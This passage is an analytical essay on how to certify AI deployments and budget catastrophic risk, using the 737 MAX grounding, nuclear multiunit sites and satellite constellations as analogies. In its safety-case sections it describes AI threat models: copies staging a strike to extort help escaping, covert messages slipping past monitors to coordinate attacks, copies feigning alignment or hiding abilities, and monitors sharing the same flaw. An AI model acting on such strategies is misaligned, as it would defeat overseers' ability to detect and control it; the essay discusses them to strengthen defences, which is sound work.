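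No guideline covered grounding. Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft, and the agency's engineers have no numerical threshold for recommending it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A Boeing official told pilots at a meeting on 27 November that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Fifteen weeks later, on 10 March 2019, the fix still wasn't ready, and the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 people.

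The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after a three-day delay. Accounts of the delay draw on the same government review but differ in emphasis. *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* (Flying) reports that the agency's engineers saw the similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials chose to wait for better data. *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* (Phelps) quotes a passage explaining that the early data were too coarse to compare with the Lion Air records.

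The December estimate also relied on a shaky assumption that 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive successfully. Because TARAM multiplies its inputs, a figure of 10% would have given 154 crashes instead of 15.4. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that when he needed a similar number for a different analysis, the pilots he asked gave hugely varying answers, and he settled on one in 100. There was some evidence that 1% was too low for MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about it.

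The National Academies made 13 recommendations for improving TARAM. The FAA compared a single best estimate with its guideline and had no rule for handling uncertainty. The National Academies recommended that the FAA collect more data or put more weight on other protections, such as backup systems, when the range of uncertainty includes the guideline. TARAM also had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform, and it treated common causes only by judgement. The FAA had no documented independent review of the results and just one recognised expert in the method. It declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers.

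These are sound criticisms, but a better estimate probably wouldn't have prevented the second crash. Even one-hundredth of the FAA's figure would have exceeded the guideline. The agency needed a rule that connected the figure to an action strong enough to protect passengers. For example, it could have decided in November to ground the fleet if Boeing missed its own six-week forecast. That rule would have taken the aircraft out of service in early January, two months before the second crash.

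The National Academies oppose giving engineers a fixed threshold for grounding, and the draft handbook likewise describes its guidelines as "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". One argument for this is that the estimates are rough and the head of the agency may know things that the calculation leaves out. But a deadline set in advance need not remove the agency head's discretion. Someone would have to decide to keep the fleet flying and defend that decision, rather than letting it fly by default.

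The FAA's responses have since become somewhat firmer. The draft handbook lowers the limit from three expected deaths to one when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the agency to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday. In January 2024, the FAA grounded the 737-9 MAX within hours of an incident over Portland. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare two sensors and push the nose down only once per event, so safety no longer depends on how fast the pilots react.

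A fleet estimate helps prevent harm only if it is tied to a response. The AI developer that accepts a 10% chance of an attempt is relying on a later withdrawal, without which the same deployment could carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Before release, it should therefore write down what counts as an attempt, who can order a withdrawal and how quickly, and what happens if a promised fix is late. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors monitor deployments continuously and revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines its safety case. People who don't profit from running the copies would then have some of the power to withdraw them.

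## Which unit should a safety argument certify?

Someone has to decide what a certification covers before auditors can revoke it. Suppose a regulator approves the deployment in the running example, and the developer later adds 50,000 copies, gives the existing copies a new tool, or replaces the model version. Whether the developer needs a new approval depends on which unit the regulator certified. That choice also affects what evidence the developer collects and which failures it may overlook.

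### From a single task to the whole industry

The smallest unit a safety argument could certify is a single task. A developer can sample thousands of tasks and count the failures, but some harms look tolerable in each task and build up over many. A copy that did 1,000 tasks a year and leaked one customer's record in each would do little harm in any single task, but would leak 1,000 records over the year.

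An argument about a copy can cover that whole year, using logs and long simulations. It can also account for the copy's tools and permissions, which are the main differences between copies with the same weights. But it doesn't depend on how many copies there are, so fleets of 1,000 and 100,000 would get the same approval.

Clymer and colleagues call a small group of AI systems, people and other software a *subsystem*. One example is a single copy and the program that monitors its output. Staged attempts to get past the monitor are good evidence about this subsystem. The monitor may also reduce what engineers have to prove about the AI itself. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose software blocks sudden large changes of direction, so that an error by the AI component is less likely to cause a crash.

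Testing subsystems one at a time can miss the limits of safeguards they share. Suppose one team of reviewers handles alarms from all 100,000 copies and can review 500 a day. Any copy tested alone would get prompt attention, but if 5,000 copies raised an alarm on the same day, the team would need ten days to review them all.

The evidence for a model version includes tests of dangerous abilities, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and records of its training. The developer can use this evidence for every copy. Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, compare the risk from a frontier model's abilities to a common cause failure, because the risk is present whatever people use the model for.

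But many hazards become visible only in a particular use. One of their examples is an AI system that recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a large, sudden dose change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Engineers retrained it with a penalty for such changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. A tester who didn't know that sudden changes can harm patients would have had no reason to count them.

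The whole deployment includes the copies, how many there are, their safeguards and their effects on one another. Nobody can fully test it before it exists. A developer can run thousands of copies together in a simulation but can't reproduce a year of contact with customers, attackers and other companies' AI systems.

The public is exposed to all developers' deployments at once. A safety argument covering all of them would need incident reports and usage figures from every company, and competitors have reasons to keep these secret. No single developer could make that argument or correct the problems it revealed.

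### A safety case in six steps

Clymer and colleagues use several of these units in one safety case, which has six steps:

1. Define the deployment and the decision that evaluators have to make.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the AI systems copying their weights off the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights without help from the AI.
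4. Divide the deployment into subsystems.
5. Show that no subsystem is likely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

In the fifth step, the developer can argue that the AI systems are incapable of causing the harm, that safeguards would stop them, or that they can be trusted not to try. If the systems are too complex for people to assess, the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

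The sixth step needs different evidence. A developer can test a subsystem's safeguards by training one AI system to attack them, but it would be much harder to train 1,000 systems to take over a mock company together. Clymer and colleagues suggest first listing the strategies that are easier for a group. One is a strike, in which systems that run hospitals or power grids threaten to stop work unless the developer helps them escape.

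The developer would then estimate whether the systems could carry out each strategy. A simultaneous attack requires a signal to start, so the developer could estimate the chance that enough secret messages would get past its monitors. It could also measure how much better AI systems get at weapons research when 10, 100 or 1,000 of them work together. This is a sensible experiment, though a trend up to 1,000 systems may not continue to 100,000, and the systems might hide their abilities. Clymer and colleagues think checking a random sample of outputs would expose extreme cases of this.

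Finally, the developer would have to rule out causes that could make many copies misbehave together. The copies might all have been pretending to share the developer's aims, or a harmful instruction might spread from one to the next. An instruction that has no visible effect at first is especially dangerous, because it can reach many copies before anyone thinks to isolate them.

### What safety engineers object to

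The BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", also has several levels. An argument about the model supports one about the system that uses it, such as a hospital's treatment software, which in turn supports an ethical argument about whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. A limit on total risk does not control that distribution. A deployment could stay within 0.1% a year even if all the risk fell on people living near one chemical plant and all the benefits went to customers elsewhere.

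Habli and colleagues criticise work on frontier AI for studying models' abilities apart from any particular use. The criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, whose first and third steps concern the setting in which a model is used. It applies better to company policies based on capability thresholds.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases cover too short a period. Most concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to release, whereas in older industries a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. They also criticise proposals for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Their own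 example lists controls during development, at release and afterwards for each of two hazards, deceptive AI and help with weapons of mass destruction.

They are right that a developer shouldn't rely on final tests, which can't come close to confirming a target of one failure in 100 billion tasks. But a model's training history is weaker evidence than an aircraft's design history. An engineer can calculate how a thicker spar affects the load a wing can bear, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects a one-in-a-billion behaviour. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that designing for safety may be one of the hardest things to achieve with frontier models.

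Critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work. A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise, a danger that the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft highlighted. Certifying a larger unit could make this worse, because a document about an entire deployment is easier to write than to check.

### The unit in current policies

AI policies mostly apply to models. Habli and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as organised around levels of ability at which a model may pose severe risks. The EU's AI Act uses training computation to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It also has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which are closer to subsystems. A model's abilities and training computation stay the same when its developer doubles the number of copies.

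Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closer to covering a deployment, because it is meant to assess total harm, which should rise with the amount of computation. But a grade such as "low" may stay the same even if use increases greatly.

### Why American nuclear limits apply to each reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same choice in the early 1980s, when it was writing its safety goals. The NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk* explains that the original proposal limited the risk from a whole site. Some commenters objected that a reactor would face tighter requirements if it shared its site with others. The commission decided not to impose "a regulatory bias against multiunit sites" and applied the limits to each reactor instead.

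As a result, the NRC says, nobody had a regulatory reason to estimate the total risk of a site with several reactors. In 1983 the commission also dropped a plan to consider severe accidents at such sites because it judged that the work would do little for safety. The United States later had 35 sites with two or three operating reactors, and analysts almost always assessed their reactors one at a time. The two-reactor study described earlier came only after the Fukushima accident.

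Karl Fleming, who introduced the beta-factor model, thinks limits on nuclear risk should apply to the whole site rather than to each reactor. One limit is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. People who live near two reactors are exposed to both, so a separate limit for each allows them about twice the risk. In *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, Fleming also argues that analysts can't work out a site's risk from studies of single reactors.

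Fleming's evidence comes from one of the rare exceptions, a 1983 study of two reactors planned for Seabrook, New Hampshire. It estimated that an accident would damage both cores 3.2 times in 100,000 years, even though the reactors shared little equipment. It also found that the harm wasn't proportional to the number of damaged reactors. For one type of accident, doubling the release of radioactive material made at least one early death about five times as likely, because it raised many people's doses above the lethal threshold. He cautions that simplified assumptions about earthquakes may have made double accidents look too frequent.

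Another American rule governs how far reactors must be from the public. If an accident at one reactor wouldn't start an accident at another, engineers calculate the distances for each reactor separately. If the reactors are connected closely enough that an accident at one could affect the safety of another, engineers must assume that all the connected reactors release radioactive material at the same time.

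An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, treating copies as separate only if the developer shows that one copy's failure wouldn't lead to another's. Otherwise the developer would have to plan for all the connected copies failing at once. The nuclear rule covers accidents that spread, but not an earthquake that strikes two unconnected reactors, so the AI rule would also need to cover flaws that the copies share.

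### A limit for each satellite

Satellite fleets are a closer match to AI deployments, because an operator may launch thousands of nearly identical units. Pieces of a satellite can survive re-entry and hit someone. Under a US guideline from 2001, the chance that a re-entering object injures or kills anyone should be less than 1 in 10,000.

The problem with applying such a limit to one satellite at a time had appeared a year earlier, when the communications company Iridium was bankrupt and there were plans to bring down all 74 of its satellites. Ailor's *Hazards of Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* gives the risk as 1 in 18,405 for one satellite, which is within the limit, and 1 in 249 for the whole fleet. The fleet stayed in orbit after the Defense Department intervened.

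SpaceX's Starlink network made the difference much larger. Its original satellites each had a risk of about 1 in 20,000, half the limit. SpaceX had approval for 12,000 satellites and expected to replace them about every five years. The chance of at least one casualty in each five-year cycle would have been

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)<sup>12,000</sup> ≈ 45%

According to the Independent Working Group of Astronomers' *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), this total became known only after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the satellites based on their individual risk.

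The fleet behind the 45% figure was never launched. SpaceX (2019) told the FCC in a letter that it would launch fewer than 75 satellites of the initial design, and that later ones would burn up completely. At 1 in 20,000 each, 75 satellites have a combined risk of about 0.4%. Redesigning every later satellite to remove the hazard reduced the risk far more than limiting the size of the fleet would have.

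It was harder to establish whether the redesign worked. In its report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), the FAA estimated that debris from 12 planned constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035. Starlink accounted for over 85% of the expected risk. But the FAA assumed that parts of Starlink's satellites would reach the ground, and said the rise in risk would be minimal if the satellites burned up as SpaceX claimed.

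SpaceX called the FAA's claims "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate", as Jones (2023) reports in *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*. It said the analysis relied on older satellites, such as Iridium's, that weren't designed to burn up. According to AccuWeather, SpaceX also complained that the report focused only on Starlink, although the estimate included other operators' fleets.

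By then more than 350 Starlink satellites had come down with no reports of debris on the ground. By the rule of three, this shows only that fewer than about 1 in 117 satellites drop debris that somebody finds and reports. Any debris would mostly fall into the sea.

In August 2024, a 2.5 kg piece of a Starlink satellite was found on a farm in Saskatchewan. In an account of how its satellites burn up, Starlink says both NASA's and the European Space Agency's software had predicted that the part would be destroyed. The satellite had come down in an unusual way after a failed launch, and the software had miscalculated how small parts heat up while still attached to a larger structure. Engineers had used the same tools to assess many satellites, so one mistake could make all their estimates of surviving debris too low, and checking each satellite separately with those tools wouldn't have revealed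 it.

Starlink now estimates that each of its newest satellites poses a risk of less than 1 in 100 million, partly because it steers them towards the open ocean. If that is correct, 10,000 of them together would pose a risk below 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for one satellite.

### Certifying the copy or the deployment

Certifying each copy has two advantages. An evaluator can examine one copy and its safeguards before release without forecasting how many customers will sign up, and large and small developers have to meet the same standard. When the FCC asked for views on limiting the combined risk of a satellite constellation, companies with large constellations unsurprisingly preferred a limit for each satellite, while other commenters preferred the combined limit.

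A limit on each deployment would require a developer with 100,000 copies to make each copy ten times safer than a competitor with 10,000, even if both served their customers equally well. But fairness between companies isn't a good reason to ignore the total risk. The NRC could have kept its limit for each reactor and still required every site to estimate its combined risk. The Space Safety Coalition, a group of satellite companies and other organisations, recommends both measures for re-entry, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per spacecraft and a yearly estimate for the whole system.

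The main drawback of certifying a deployment is repeated work. If a developer needed a new review every time its fleet doubled, it would go through six while growing from 1,000 copies to 100,000. A regulator could reduce this work by approving a copy's design for a stated maximum number of copies. For example, a design with a demonstrated risk of one in a billion per copy-year would reach the 0.1% budget at 1 million copies, so the developer could expand to that number without repeating the calculation.

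A limit on the number of copies is enough only when one copy's failure doesn't spread to others. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) studies how fragments from broken-up satellites hit other satellites and create more fragments. Eutelsat's planned constellation of 528 satellites is large enough for its fragments to increase, whereas a planned Starlink constellation of 15,000 is not. The result depends on the satellites' orbits, size and ability to manoeuvre as well as their number. Similarly, 10,000 AI copies that can message each other freely may be more dangerous than 100,000 that can't.

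### Limits that stop at the company's door

Even a limit on each deployment doesn't cap the total risk across developers, because each new company adds another 0.1% of permitted risk. It also gives companies a reason to split up. If the developer in the running example divided the same copies equally between two subsidiaries, and each got its own budget, the total permitted risk would double.

Lewis finds a similar effect in orbit. Eutelsat's planned constellation and its existing OneWeb fleet are each below the size at which fragments would multiply without limit, but they exceed it when treated as one system, at least if each satellite operates for five years rather than eight. A regulator that assesses the two fleets separately could therefore miss the danger.

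A shared budget would solve this in principle, but somebody would have to divide it. The FAA lists the difficulties of doing so for satellites. If the regulator allots risk in order of application, early applicants may take it all. If it gives equal shares, it needs every application at the start of the year. It also has to decide whether a satellite's risk counts in the year of launch or the year of re-entry, which may be hard to predict. AI would raise this timing problem too, for example with weapons that take years to develop.

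National limits also leave some activity abroad uncovered. The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, and an AI developer can likewise run copies in another country.

A regulator could begin by measuring the total risk without dividing it. It would require every developer to report its exposure and estimated risk for the same harms over the same period, then add up the results and publish the range. It would also have to look for causes that affect several companies, such as a software library or model that many of them use. The sum would be rough, but it would show whether the total was growing and give the regulator a starting point if it later wanted to set a limit.

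### Dividing the budget among three layers

For a single developer, it is probably best to certify the deployment and build its safety case from arguments about smaller units. The developer would address shared flaws once for each model version, local failures for each kind of subsystem, and interactions and scale for the deployment. Here is one way to divide the running example's 0.1%, using hypothetical shares and success rates.

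| Layer | Share of the yearly budget | What the share allows | What calls for a new argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version: flaws in the weights | 0.05% | A 5% chance of a flaw that leads copies to attempt a catastrophe, if there is a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one | A new version, or weaker monitoring |
| Subsystem: local failures | 0.02% | One failure in 500 million copy-years | New tools or permissions, or more copies |
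| Deployment: interactions and scale | 0.03% | A 0.3% chance of a joint attempt, if 10% of joint attempts succeed | More copies, or new ways for them to communicate |

Shared flaws get the largest part of the risk budget because one flaw can affect every copy and testing is poor at ruling out rare flaws. The 5% covers every version the developer uses during the year, so if it releases four, each can have at most a 1.25% chance of such a flaw. The table gives joint attempts a higher success rate because the developer has less time to react, so these attempts must be much less likely.

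The subsystem share doesn't have to be divided equally among the copies. Take the earlier fleet of 99,000 chat copies and 1,000 copies with server access, and suppose their estimated risks covered only local failures. The chat copies, at one in a billion each, would use about half of the 0.02%. That would leave one in 10 million for each copy with server access, so those copies would have to be 100 times safer than they are now. They needed to be only 11 times safer when the whole budget was available for such failures.

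By the union bound, the total stays within 0.1% as long as every route to catastrophe appears in at least one layer. Counting a failure twice makes the result more cautious, but leaving one out can make it wrong. For example, if a flaw in the weights leads copies to cooperate in an attack, the team studying the version might see nothing wrong with a copy working alone, and the team studying interactions might assume the version is sound. One person or group therefore has to be responsible for the whole argument, which would also meet part of Feakins and colleagues' objection to separate safety cases.

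The layers also depend on one another's numbers. Clymer and colleagues give the rule for the chance that two things both go wrong:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A* | *B*) × P(*B*)

Here *B* is a flaw in the version, and *A* is an attempt that succeeds before the developer catches one. The first factor is the chance of *A* when the flaw is present. It is 1% in the table, so the risk is 1% × 5% = 0.05%. If the monitors are copies of the same version, the flaw may affect them too. If this raised the chance of success to 50%, the risk would be 2.5%, or 25 times the budget, even though tests using monitors without the flaw would still have given 1%. The developer has to measure the chance of success with monitors that also have the flaw, or use monitors that don't share the weights.

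Growth affects the layers differently. If the developer expands to 1 million copies, the argument about the version may still hold, as long as attempts don't arrive faster than the developer can respond. Unless each copy becomes safer, the local risk rises from 0.02% to 0.2%, which is twice the whole budget. The number of pairs of copies that could influence each other rises a hundredfold, so the developer needs new evidence about how copies behave together before it expands.
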